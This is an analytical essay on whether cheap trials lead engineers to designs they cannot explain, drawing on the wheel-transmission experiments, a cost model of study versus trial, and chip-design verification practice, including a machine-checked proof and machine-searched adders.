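# Does cheap experimentation lead engineers to designs nobody understands?

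## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Engineers find new designs partly by thinking and partly by trying things out. When another trial costs very little, a team can test thousands of designs and keep the best one without working out why it works best. The question is whether this happens in practice, and whether people then rely on products that nobody understands.

A trial is one cycle of making a candidate design and measuring how well it does. Experimentation is cheaper when one more trial takes less money and time. Search means generating many candidates and keeping those that score best on any given measurement. A design is interpretable if its makers can say why it works and predict what a change to it would do, and opaque if it works but they can do neither.

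The worry is older than the current AI research tools. In *Intellectual Debt*, the Harvard legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2019) used the title phrase for what people take on when they accept an answer that works and put off explaining it. His main example is drug discovery, where companies long tried substances on mice and carried the promising ones forward. Aspirin dates from 1897, but nobody explained how it works until 1995. Machine learning spreads the same habit to many other fields, because a trained system keeps giving right answers and people accept them "without independently trying to ascertain the theories that might animate them". Zittrain doesn't think all such debt is bad. It is reasonable to take a life-saving drug whose mechanism is unknown, and nobody needs a theory of pizza toppings. He worries about debts that nobody records. People without a theory get no warning when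 conditions change, and unexplained systems interact in ways that no one foresaw.

Opaque designs also arise without cheap trials. Aspirin was opaque, though nobody in 1897 could test compounds by the thousand. John Wentworth's essay *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* gives a much older example. Over generations, South American growers found a laborious way to leach the cyanide out of manioc, a root crop, without knowing the chemistry. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa but left out the extra steps because they saw no point in them, and people slowly fell ill. The growers' trials were far from cheap. So an opaque design in a field with cheap trials proves little by itself, and one has to show that the cheap trials caused the opacity.

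### Four links

The claim is a chain, and any link can break while the others hold:

1. Cheaper trials lead teams to run more trials.
2. Teams that run more trials reason less beforehand.
3. Teams that reason less beforehand understand the winning design less.
4. People find it harder to oversee a design that they understand less.

Oversight means the ability of people to check what a system produces, find its faults, and correct or stop it.

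When experiments become cheaper, a team might keep the savings instead of running more experiments. It might run more but think just as hard, since somebody has to decide what to try next. It might skip the thinking and still find a design that is easy to explain. Testing might also be enough for a regulator to control an unexplained product.

The easiest part of the claim to believe is that people use cheap trials once they have them. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) examines behavioural experiments in which language models replace human participants. Having to recruit and pay people limits how many set-ups researchers try, but with a language model each further set-up takes seconds and costs cents. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a test for anchoring, the effect of a first number on later estimates, varying the model, the prompt, the question and other details.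 Some versions gave strong human-like anchoring, some gave none and some gave the reverse, so a researcher who reported only one could have announced almost any result. This shows how much room there is to search for a result, but not how many researchers do so. It also points to a hazard separate from opacity, since with enough trials the best score may just be luck.

### Explaining, predicting and checking

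Engineers who say they understand a design can mean at least three things. They may be able to explain how the parts produce the behaviour. They may be able to predict the effect of a change. Or they may only have checked that the output is right.

Philosophers have worked on the first two. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (de Jong and De Haro, 2025) treats understanding a technology as an ability that varies with a person's role. A taxi driver understands a car well enough to drive it but perhaps not well enough to mend it. De Jong and De Haro propose measuring this ability with what-if questions about changes to an artefact's structure, its performance or its fitness for a purpose. On their account, an artefact is intelligible to someone who can recognise the characteristic consequences of running it without running it. This test is usable because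 an assessor can put the questions to a design team and mark the answers. But they also hold that the ability to design a suitable artefact requires understanding it at a technical level. A team that got a working design from a search but failed the what-if questions about its structure would be a counterexample.

A surrogate model is a fast learned model that predicts the result of a slow simulation or a physical test. It may predict the effect of a change very well without giving its users any explanation of the cause.

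Checking is possible without either, as an extreme case in mathematics now shows. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checking programs had accepted the proof. One of them checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to the log that Sutherland (2026) kept at MIT, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge published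 no paper in ordinary language to go with the code. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written version would fill some 60,000 pages and that mathematicians understand almost none of it, so they know that the proof is correct but can't say how it works.

Even here, checking requires people to understand the statement, though not the proof. A Lean check establishes that code proves the statement written in it, but somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the theorem people care about. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but such vetting has not always been done. Roughly 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for non-specialists, warns that in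 many cases nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-written code needs. In engineering, the counterpart of the statement is the score. A team can do without understanding how its winning design works, provided it knows exactly what the score measures.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) would not accept even that. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, they argue that a theorem becomes knowledge only once people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that a flood of unreadable proofs uses up the attention this requires. This seems right as a complaint about what mathematicians learn, but it gives no reason to think that the Riemann proof contains a mistake. Learning nothing from a proof is a different problem from having reason to doubt it, and an engineer with an opaque design may have either problem or both.

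### When thinking first pays

A toy calculation with made-up numbers shows how the price of a trial affects what a sensible team does.

Suppose that exactly one of n candidate designs works. A team that tests them one by one in random order expects to go through about n/2 of them. Alternatively it can first spend S on study (reading, theory, simulation) that narrows the field to n/k candidates, and then expect n/(2k) trials. If a trial costs c, study pays when

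S < c × (n/2) × (1 − 1/k), approximately.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, k = 20, and a study costs $50,000. The study cuts the expected number of trials by 475, from 500 to 25. The two prices below are roughly what a drug compound cost before and after chemists learned to make compounds in bulk.

| | $7,500 a trial | $10 a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Trials only | $3,750,000 | $5,000 |
| Study, then trials | $237,500 | $50,250 |
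| Worth of the 475 trials saved | about $3.6 million | $4,750 |

In this example, studying the problem first saves money only if a trial costs more than about $105. At $7,500 per trial, the study is clearly worthwhile. At $10, the team does better if it replaces the study with more trials. It then runs 500 trials instead of 25, but its total spending on trials still falls from $187,500 to $5,000.

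The result depends on the ratio between the cost of study and the cost of a trial. Study is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 475 trials. If study gets cheaper as fast as trials do, for example because software does the reading, the result stays the same.

Study could still be worthwhile when trials are cheap, for two other reasons. The first, and Wentworth's main point, is that its results can be reused. Someone who has to cross a maze only once may as well try paths, but someone who has to cross it many times, from different starting points, gains by learning its layout. In the toy case, at $10 a trial, the $50,000 study pays for itself if its results serve eleven similar projects. The second is that teams with cheap trials may take on larger problems. Above about 10,500 candidates, the study is worth its cost again even at $10 a trial. So whether cheap trials replace theory depends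 a good deal on whether people keep solving the same problems once trials are cheap.

The calculation favors study in one respect, because it assumes that studying never leads engineers to reject the design that works. Theories are sometimes wrong, and a team that tests everything will find working designs that a confident theorist would have rejected.

### Explaining the winner afterwards

Cheap trials also help engineers understand their designs. To explain a winning design, engineers run controlled tests on it, such as ablations, in which they remove or change one part to learn what that part does. If an explanation takes m tests at c dollars each, plus analyst time costing A, the total cost is mc + A. With 200 tests and $30,000 of analyst time, the explanation costs $1.53 million at $7,500 a test and $32,000 at $10 a test.

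So the fall in price that made theory a waste of money beforehand also makes it nearly fifty times cheaper to get afterwards. In Zittrain's terms, borrowing and repaying both become easier. Arithmetic can't determine which effect is stronger. After a $5,000 search, a manager who already has a working product may be reluctant to spend $32,000 on an explanation.

Analyst time also rises from 2% of the total cost at the high test price to 94% at the low one. Cutting the price of a test again, from $10 to $1, would save only $1,800. Below $10 a test, the limit is the number of people available to study the results. A search that produced a hundred winners a year would need $3 million of analyst time.

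Some theorists expect the same bottleneck in checking. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical treatment of discovery by AI, considers a system that has to verify every candidate it generates. If verification takes far more resources than generation, making generation more efficient hardly speeds up discovery, because the capacity for verification sets the pace. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents a similar economic model, in which computing power keeps lowering the cost of doing a task while the cost of verifying it depends on human time. Both results come from models, not measurements, and both depend on checking taking a lot of time or resources, which it didn't for the Riemann proof. Where a machine can do the checking, the shortage of human time delays explanation and very little else, but no machine can do this for a drug or an aircraft.

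### How much each trial teaches

How much a trial reveals matters as well as its price. *Modes of Experimentation* (Stefan Thomke, Eric von Hippel and Roland Franke, 1998) borrows an example from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, which makes 100^10 combinations. If nothing indicates a correct setting until all ten dials are right, a burglar has to try half the combinations on average, which would take about 1,600 years at a billion tries a second. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 tries for each, and open the door after about 500 tries.

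No plausible fall in the price of a trial would help the burglar as much as the click does. The click also changes the best strategy, because he can now try the dials in sequence and listen, which would be pointless on the silent safe. Afterwards he can say what each dial must read and what will happen if someone moves the fourth one, though he may have no idea how a lock works. A search that returns one score per candidate is closer to the silent safe, while one that records how each part behaved gives its users material for an explanation.

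The kind of candidate being searched also matters. Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* contrasts search with traditional design, in which engineers divide a thing into parts as they build it and can explain each part simply and accurately. Flint argues that most possible artefacts can't be explained this way. Most computer programs that would run, for example, are too tangled. A search that rewards only performance will therefore usually find a tangled design. This is the best argument for expecting search to produce designs nobody understands, but it applies to enormous, unstructured spaces, not to a search over the thickness of a beam, where every candidate is an ordinary beam.

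### Does oversight need understanding?

Flint thinks so, for anything complicated. A neural network trained to sort lists of whole numbers might pass every test it is given, but infinitely many lists would remain untried, some longer than any in the test set. Flint would not rely on such a network where lives were at risk without taking it apart and seeing what each piece does. American aviation regulators likewise want a description of a new aircraft's subsystems as well as test results.

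Drug regulators do not always require an explanation of how a drug works, even though the human body is complex. They approved modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, although its mechanism is unknown according to its package insert. Formal verification, a computer-checked proof that a design meets its stated specification, also lets people oversee a design they cannot explain, because the proof covers every case within the specification, including those nobody tried. So the claim that people cannot oversee what they cannot explain is too strong. The danger is greatest where conditions may change and no specification covers the new ones, as happened with manioc in Africa.

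There may also be slower damage that no study of a single product would detect. Catalini and colleagues argue that people become expert checkers by doing routine work, so automating that work shrinks the future supply of checkers. If junior engineers never have to reason their way to a design, fewer senior engineers may later be able to judge one.

### What a good test would look like

The cleanest test would give similar teams the same design problem and randomly assign them cheap or expensive trials. The experimenter would count the trials and collect any predictions the teams wrote before each one. Afterwards, each team would answer what-if questions about the design it chose. To measure oversight, the experimenter could hide a fault in each chosen design and time how long outsiders take to find it. If the teams with cheap trials wrote fewer predictions but answered the questions just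 as well, that would count against the claim that engineers who reason less beforehand understand the result less.

Industry seldom provides such a clean comparison, because cheap trials tend to arrive together with faster computers, harder problems and different staff, any of which could make designs more opaque. Records are also incomplete, since failed trials and discarded hunches are rarely published. For experiments on AI agents, Vaccaro proposes that researchers register their hypotheses in advance and disclose how many versions they have already tried. The same practice would help here by recording both the reasoning and the search.

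The what-if questions should be about changes that are hard to test, such as ten years of wear or a rare combination of faults, because these distinguish a team that understands its design from one that doesn't. When a trial costs $10, an engineer can make an ordinary change to see what it does, and may reasonably see no point in being able to predict the result.

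## A laboratory test: people improving a wheel they do not understand

Companies record how well their designs perform but rarely test whether their engineers understand why. In an experiment published in 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi measured how fast people's wheels rolled and separately tested how well the same people could predict what other wheels would do.

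The researchers wanted to know how prehistoric people managed to design things as difficult as bows and kayaks. Anthropologists disagree about this. Some think people worked out how these things function, while others think each generation kept small improvements that it mostly didn't understand.

### Twenty-five trials

The wheel had four spokes, each with a sliding weight, and it rolled on a thin axle down a sloping track about one metre long. Each weight had 12 possible positions, which makes 12^4 = 20,736 arrangements. A student in Lille chose an arrangement on a computer, an experimenter set the weights and released the wheel, and the computer displayed its speed. After five trials the student left, and the next student saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. There were fourteen chains of five students, so each chain tried at most 25 of the 20,736 arrangements.

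Two properties determine how long the wheel takes. Its moment of inertia is how strongly it resists a change in its spin, which is lowest when all the weights are close to the hub. Its centre of mass is the point where it would balance, and the wheel gets a better start if this point is high up and on the downhill side. Moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also raises the moment of inertia, which slows the wheel. Good wheels have only the top weight, or the top and downhill weights, further out and the rest near the hub.

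After the trials, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. The wheels differed in moment of inertia in five pairs and in centre of mass in the other five. De Jong and De Haro recommend what-if questions of this sort.

The wheels got faster, but the students did no better on the test. The average speed on a student's last trial rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, which cut the time for a run from about 29 seconds to 25. The maximum possible speed was about 154 metres an hour. The average test score went from 4.60 to 4.47 out of 10.

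Derex's data don't support his remark, quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, that the students "had no clue about why it works". Blind guessing among three answers would earn about 3.3 points, and the students scored higher. They also mostly kept the centre of mass in the middle of the wheel or in the quadrant where it helps, rather than trying arrangements at random. Olivier Morin, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute who had no part in the study, told Scientific American that an imperfect understanding of a technology is still some understanding. Derex and Boyd later stated the claim more carefully in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*. They accept that reasoning may help people improve a technology, and claim only that the technology can improve without people understanding it any better.

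The experiment's main limitation for engineers is that a new student took over each chain after every five trials. The fifth student inherited a nearly optimal wheel but had watched only five runs and seen the results of two more. The flat scores therefore show that understanding did not build up along the chain, but not how much one person would learn from all 25 trials. The closest industrial equivalent is a team that takes over a working product from people who have left, with a record of only their last two versions. The students' bonuses also depended mostly on the wheel's speed, and only €5 depended on the test.

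### Passing on a theory

In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a theory of the wheel, in under 340 characters, for the next student to read. Speed rose no faster than in the chains without theories. Test scores barely changed, though students at the end of these chains did slightly better than those who had inherited no theory.

Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 read about inertia, 17 read about the centre of mass, 18 read something irrelevant, and only six read about both principles. Reading a partial theory narrowed what students tried. Those who had read about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They then did better on the inertia questions and worse on the centre-of-mass questions, while students who had read about the centre of mass did the opposite.

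Students who read the theory may have overlooked the other property because of it, or because they never ran a wheel that would have revealed it. To find out which, the researchers looked at students who had inherited no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels. These students' scores were lopsided in the same way, whereas students who had built various types of wheel did about equally well on both sets of questions. So the range of designs that people try seems to affect what they learn. The evidence is only suggestive, because the students chose their own wheels, and those who never shifted the centre of mass may have understood it least to begin with. If the effect is real, cheap trials could help understanding, since a team that can afford many trials can vary everything.

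The narrowing did not make the wheels slower in this experiment. With only two properties involved, knowing more about one made up for knowing less about the other. Derex and his co-authors doubt that this would hold for a design with many properties.

### The dispute about the test

Osiurak, Reynaud and colleagues in Lyon noticed that "no difference" was never the right answer on the test. A student who assumed that all three answers were equally common would have picked it about a third of the time and lost those marks regardless of what they knew. According to the group's own account, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, they rebuilt the wheel with a steel axle instead of a wooden one and added a control group of people who never used the wheel. They also wrote two new tests of 24 questions. Each question had four possible answers, and "no difference" was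 not one of them. In their results, published in Nature Human Behaviour as *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, speed rose along the chains as before, but this time understanding rose too.

The objection is a good one, but it can't explain the whole disagreement. If students in every generation wasted a third of their answers, all the scores would be too low, and any rise would look a third smaller than it was but would not disappear. The Lille estimate was also imprecise. Its 95% interval for the change per generation ran from a loss of 0.34 points to a gain of 0.25, so a gain of one point over the whole chain was still possible, or 1.5 points after allowing for the wasted answers. The Lille team could therefore have missed a modest rise, and the two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

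The disputed "no difference" option also has some merit. A student who believes the centre of mass is irrelevant will honestly choose it for half the questions. A two-answer test would make that student guess on those questions and, on average, get half of them right by luck.

A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), took out the option but kept the ten pairs. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, they tested 90 people in 18 chains at the University of Gothenburg. Test scores rose only slightly. The researchers also marked each person's written theory from 0 to 4, and the marks rose by about 0.4 a generation until the fourth. People with faster wheels tended to write better theories, but test scores were not related to wheel speed or to the quality of the theories. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test is faulty, because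 people practise building wheels but are tested on comparing them.

They may be right, but copying would produce much the same results. Everyone after the first person in a chain had read a predecessor's theory and could repeat it with small corrections, so the theories would improve along the chain while test scores stayed flat. Wheel speed also rose along the chain, so better theories would go with faster wheels even if nobody's insight had made a wheel faster. Someone who can write down the right explanation but can't pick the faster of two wheels doesn't understand the wheel very well.

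In one of the Gothenburg conditions, the experimenter twice stopped people during their trials to ask about their reasoning. The interruptions made no clear difference, but with only six chains in each condition, a small effect would have been hard to detect.

The Lyon group has since found the same rise again in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*. People received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors, but both the design and their understanding of it still improved. In an encyclopedia entry, *Cumulative Culture*, Derex (2026) writes that nobody yet knows whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or only benefits from it.

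People who work with a device probably come to understand it somewhat better. But in all three cities the wheels came close to their top speed by the fourth generation, when many of their makers still only partly understood why. Anyone who knows some mechanics could easily have explained the wheels to the students who built them.

### Bows, flowers and fish

The students' low scores in the laboratory might reflect a lack of interest in the wheel, but gaps in understanding also appear among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania who get most of their meat with bows. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) reports on interviews with 64 skilled Hadza bow-makers aged 15 to 77. Jacob Harris, Brian Wood and Boyd, one of the designers of the wheel experiment, wanted to know whether these men could predict the effect of small changes, such as a greater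 distance between string and bow. The men understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and older men did no better than younger ones. Boys start making bows as early as age three, so the gaps remained despite decades of practice. Hadza men still make good bows, partly by following custom.

But keeping whatever scores best doesn't always work. Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, had 480 people feed blue, yellow or red nutrients to nine plants on a screen. The best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, the cheapest. When the plants were grey, solutions improved over four generations. When the plants were coloured, many people matched the nutrients to the flowers, for example by mixing blue and red for a purple flower. This cost about five times as much as the best solution, and scores did not rise significantly.

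The people with coloured plants could see their predecessors' scores, and 78% of the time they chose to learn from the top scorer. But they tried too few different solutions. Only 52% of their solutions were distinct, compared with 78% for people with grey plants. An appealing but wrong theory can therefore hinder a search even when trials are free and feedback is immediate. A computer that generated candidates at random would not have this bias.

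People also have more use for reasons when conditions change. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025) describes a fishing game in which 1,093 people left advice for later players. The researchers passed on advice from successful players more often. In half of the groups, each bait tended to catch the same fish throughout, and by the last generation 95.5% of messages named a bait while only 23.6% named a fish. In the other groups, the baits swapped effects between generations. In these groups, 78.7% of the final messages named a fish, and players more often explained which bait caught which fish. Those explanations were often out of date when later players read them, and these groups did not improve over the generations. So when conditions are stable, people tend to hand down a recipe without its reasons, as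 the manioc growers did.

### The missing price

None of the wheel experiments varied the cost of a trial. Every participant had five trials, so the results can't show whether cheaper trials would have made people think less or understand less.

Experiments with puzzles have varied how much effort each move takes. Waldron, Patrick and colleagues (2006), in *Planning with Information Access Costs in Mind*, asked 72 students to slide coloured blocks around a grid until they matched a target pattern. Half of the students moved a block by pressing an arrow key. The others had to type a command, which took about 2.5 seconds longer. Students using the arrow keys averaged 44.6 moves per puzzle, compared with 35.8 for those who typed. They also paused for less time between moves and made more mistakes. O'Hara and Payne had found much the same in 1998 with a sliding-tile puzzle. In these puzzles,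 making moves easier led people to make more of them and to plan less before each one, even though the difference was only a matter of seconds.

Waldron and colleagues also varied how easily students could check the target pattern. Some could see it all the time, while others had to uncover it and wait 2.5 seconds for each look. Students who had to wait looked about five times per puzzle instead of 49, relied on memory, and needed more moves (42.4 against 38.0). As in the earlier toy calculation, the effort needed to study the problem also mattered.

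But sliding a block is not much like testing a design, because the student already knows what each move will do and only has to work out a good sequence. The researchers also did not test what the students understood afterwards. An experimenter could combine the two approaches by giving some people five runs of the wheel and others fifty. The outcome is hard to guess, because people with fifty runs would have less reason to think before each one but ten times as many results to learn from.

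## Programmable and custom chips: one job at two prices per trial

Engineers can often build the same circuit in a programmable chip or a custom chip, but each trial costs far more with a custom chip. A programmable chip leaves the factory as a grid of general-purpose logic blocks joined by switches. The designer sets the switches by loading a file, which takes minutes, and can load a corrected file the same afternoon. A custom chip's circuit is permanent. The factory prints it using masks, which work like stencils for the chip's layers, so a designer who finds a mistake has to pay for new masks and wait weeks for new chips.

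EDACafe's *Economics of ASICs* gives rough 1990s figures for programmable chips and custom ones, also called ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits). The fixed costs of a typical project came to about $21,800 with a programmable chip and $146,000 with a custom one. Each programmable chip then cost $39 and each custom chip $8, so the custom version was cheaper overall for a company that needed more than about 4,000. But if a custom design failed, the manufacturer charged for another pass, and its fees ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000. The gap has since widened. A set of masks for the most advanced custom chips now costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*.

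### Thomke's comparison

Stefan Thomke of Harvard Business School, one of the three researchers who used the example of the burglar and the safe, saw that this difference could show how the price of a trial affects engineers' work. He began with a field study at a technology company in Massachusetts and then surveyed designers across the United States, according to INFORMS's *Get It Wrong the First Time, Says Harvard Professor* (1998). Hundreds replied. Thomke's *Managing Experimentation in the Design of New Products* (1998) compared similar projects in the two technologies. The teams with programmable chips built many prototypes and needed fewer person-months, by a factor of 2.2. He attributed over 43% of the difference in effort to how the teams experimented.

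If a programmable project took 10 person-months, a similar custom project took 22. Of the 12 extra person-months, about five came from the experimentation strategy and about seven from other differences between the projects.

Both groups could also test their designs in simulation. Simulating a chip is slow, but it usually gives engineers much more information per run than a prototype, which makes the cause of an error easier to find. A prototype is more accurate and may run far faster. Thomke advised starting with simulation, while there are many errors to find, and switching to prototypes once they become the more efficient way to find the next error.

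To illustrate this rule with invented numbers, suppose a new design contains 100 errors, each week of simulation costs $10,000 and finds 30% of the remaining errors, and each prototype reveals one error.

| | Programmable chip | Custom chip |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a prototype | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Weeks of simulation before switching | 4 | 16 |
| Errors left at the switch | 24 | 0.3 on average |
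| Total cost of finding the errors | $64,000 | $193,000 |

The team with cheap prototypes is right to stop simulating after four weeks, with 24 errors still in the design. This is the second step in the claim, that teams with cheap trials reason less beforehand, and here reasoning less is good management. The team still simulates for those four weeks because simulation is the cheaper way to find the first 76 errors.

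In practice, teams didn't always follow this logic. INFORMS reports that some designers gave up simulation too early because their allotted time ran out, and that rivalry between simulation and prototype teams also distorted the choice between the two methods. A team may therefore skip analysis for reasons unrelated to the price of a trial.

Thomke didn't assign the projects at random, so companies may have chosen programmable chips for their easier jobs, and matching similar projects only partly corrects for that. He also measured effort and didn't test what the designers understood about their finished circuits. A team that found its last 24 errors by trial may have learned as much as a team that found its errors in simulation, or it may just have changed things until the chip worked.

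Cheap prototypes may not make errors easy to understand. *survey of bottlenecks in fpga 30* (2010), a blog post, describes a survey by Rocketblog and the FPGA Journal on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), the main type of programmable chip. Engineers working on complex FPGAs needed more than 100 iterations on average to get one working, and long delays came mainly from tracking down errors in the design code. The engineers could load a new version whenever they liked, but they still had to work out what was wrong with the old one.

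### Most chips now fail the first time

Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, has surveyed the industry with the Wilson Research Group since 2007. In the latest survey, only 5% of respondents working on custom chips said their first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Harry Foster, the company's chief scientist for verification (checking that a design does what it should), announced the figure in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

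Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives earlier figures of 32% in 2020 and 24% in 2022. Part of the fall between 2022 and 2024 may come from asking different people. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that in 2024 the researchers stopped recruiting from industry lists and began using a sample provider. This change doesn't affect the falls from 2020 to 2022 and after 2024, though 5% of the 320 custom-chip respondents is only about 16 people.

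The percentages also make the change look larger than it may be. If serious errors occur independently and all chips are equally prone to them, a success rate of 32% means the average design reaches the factory with about 1.1 serious errors, and a rate of 5% means about three. Three errors is a small number for a modern chip, but each additional pass through the factory is very expensive.

*Less than one-in-five FPGA projects avoid bug escapes* (Dempsey, 2020) reported that only 17% of programmable chip projects in 2020 went into production without a significant bug. By 2024 the share had fallen to 13%, according to Siemens EDA's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), and the company's executive findings from the 2026 survey describe a further rise in escaped bugs. Dempsey calls this measure broadly comparable to the one for custom chips, but the two count failures at different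 stages. Engineers find most faults in a custom chip when the first samples come back, before any customer has one. An escaped bug in a programmable chip is already in a product, although the maker can often fix it by sending out a new file.

Many teams that use programmable chips still check a design very little before trying it on a real chip, because they want to reach the laboratory quickly. This is the best evidence here for the second link. Siemens EDA says the habit worked for simple chips but is increasingly impractical for complex ones. The company has an interest in saying so, since it sells tools for earlier checking, but its account fits the switching rule.

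Mistakes are expensive for custom teams, so they do a lot of checking first. Verification took about half of project time in the 2026 survey, and Foster thinks it should take 60–70% of the engineering effort. The trade site SemiWiki reported that the number of verification engineers grew by 144% between 2014 and 2022, while the number of design engineers grew by 50%. Projects now have about as many verification engineers as design engineers, and the design engineers say they spend around half their time on verification. If verification engineers do nothing else, verification takes up about three quarters of the two groups' combined time.

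But much of this work consists of running tests in simulation, and a simulated test is also a cheap trial. The high price of manufacturing has led custom teams to think harder, but also to run many more trials on computers. Expensive trials evidently don't guarantee that engineers understand what they have designed, since 95% of custom teams still don't succeed the first time. Foster warns against blaming any single cause. He points out that chips now contain many processors running software, and that failures also come from firmware, power, timing and security.

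### Circuits that nobody reads

In one sense, engineers stopped understanding their chips decades ago. A modern chip has billions of transistors, and no person has read the wiring of any large part of one. Engineers describe what the circuit should do in a language such as Verilog, which looks like ordinary program code. A logic synthesis program turns this description into millions of gates, the small circuits that compute AND, OR and similar operations. It also rearranges the gates to make the chip smaller or faster, often so much that an engineer would struggle to recognise the original design.

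This search produces unreadable designs, but that causes little trouble because engineers can check the designs against a version they can read. They can do this with an equivalence checker, a program that proves that two versions of a circuit give the same outputs for every possible input.

Take the circuit that decides whether to carry a 1 when adding two binary digits, a and b, plus a carry c from the previous column. The answer should be 1 if at least two of the three inputs are 1. Here are two ways to build it:

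- Circuit A: (a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b))
- Circuit B: (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The truth table lists every case.

| a | b | c | a OR b | a XOR b | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
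| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The circuits differ internally in the last two rows, but a AND b is 1 there, so the difference doesn't affect the output. A synthesis program can replace one circuit with the other without reporting the change.

A table won't work for larger circuits. An adder for two 64-bit numbers has 128 inputs, so its table would need about 3.4 × 10^38 rows. Instead, the checker matches up the registers (the cells that store values between ticks of the clock) in the two versions and compares the logic between registers piece by piece. It joins each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 only if they differ, and then tries to prove that no input can produce a 1. If it finds an input that does, it reports that input. For example, if the synthesis program had dropped "a AND b" from circuit B,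 the checker might return a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, and an engineer could trace the mistake from there.

This method requires a trustworthy description to compare the gates with. The circuit that a researcher evolved on a real chip in 1996 had no such description, and nobody can write a truth table for radio chips designed by machine search, since their signals vary continuously. Even for ordinary digital chips, a proof that the gates match the description doesn't help if the description is wrong. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) warns that even if every block is correct and every formal check passes, the product can still fail when hardware, software and power management interact in ways that no team wrote down.

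### Adders found by machine

Nvidia has used search to design the adders themselves. The method, which Rajarshi Roy and colleagues described in *PrefixRL* (2021), shows how a search can be both very free and quite safe.

The slow part of adding is the carry, because a carry from the first column may affect the last one. Designers therefore ask two questions about each block of neighbouring columns. Does the block create a carry (G), and would it pass on a carry that came in from below (P)? They can then join an upper and a lower block into one:

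G = G(upper) OR (P(upper) AND G(lower))

P = P(upper) AND P(lower)

The joined block sends out a carry if its upper part creates one, or if its lower part creates one and the upper part passes it on. The columns must stay in order, but the designer can group them in any way without changing the answer. Joining 64 columns one after another takes 63 steps. Joining them in pairs, then joining the pairs, and so on takes six, but a circuit that supplies every column with its carry this quickly needs more gates. The designer can choose from a vast number of groupings between these extremes.

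PrefixRL searches possible arrangements of an adder's joining points by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards. At each step the network adds or removes one joining point, and the program makes any repairs needed to keep the adder valid. A synthesis program then builds the circuit and measures its size and delay, which determine the reward. The best 64-bit adders were up to 30% smaller than established designs of the same speed. Each trial took little computing time, but training for the 64-bit case took more than 32,000 hours of graphics-processor time in total. Nvidia said in 2022 that its Hopper processor contained nearly 13,000 instances of circuits designed by AI.

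By the what-if test, engineers understand such an adder's function well but its performance poorly. They can say exactly what any joining point computes, and can predict that a valid regrouping will still add correctly. But without running the synthesis program again, nobody can easily say why this grouping is smaller than similar ones, or how much larger the circuit would get if one point moved. Measuring the performance takes under a minute or so, and a wrong guess about it would waste some silicon without making the sums wrong.

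### The AlphaChip dispute

Results are harder to measure when people disagree about what to compare. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google, described a learning system, later named AlphaChip, that decides where to put a chip's large components, such as blocks of memory. It places them one at a time and receives a score based mainly on the estimated length of the wires and how crowded they are. The paper reported that the system produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts in under six hours. Google used it in several generations of its AI processors.

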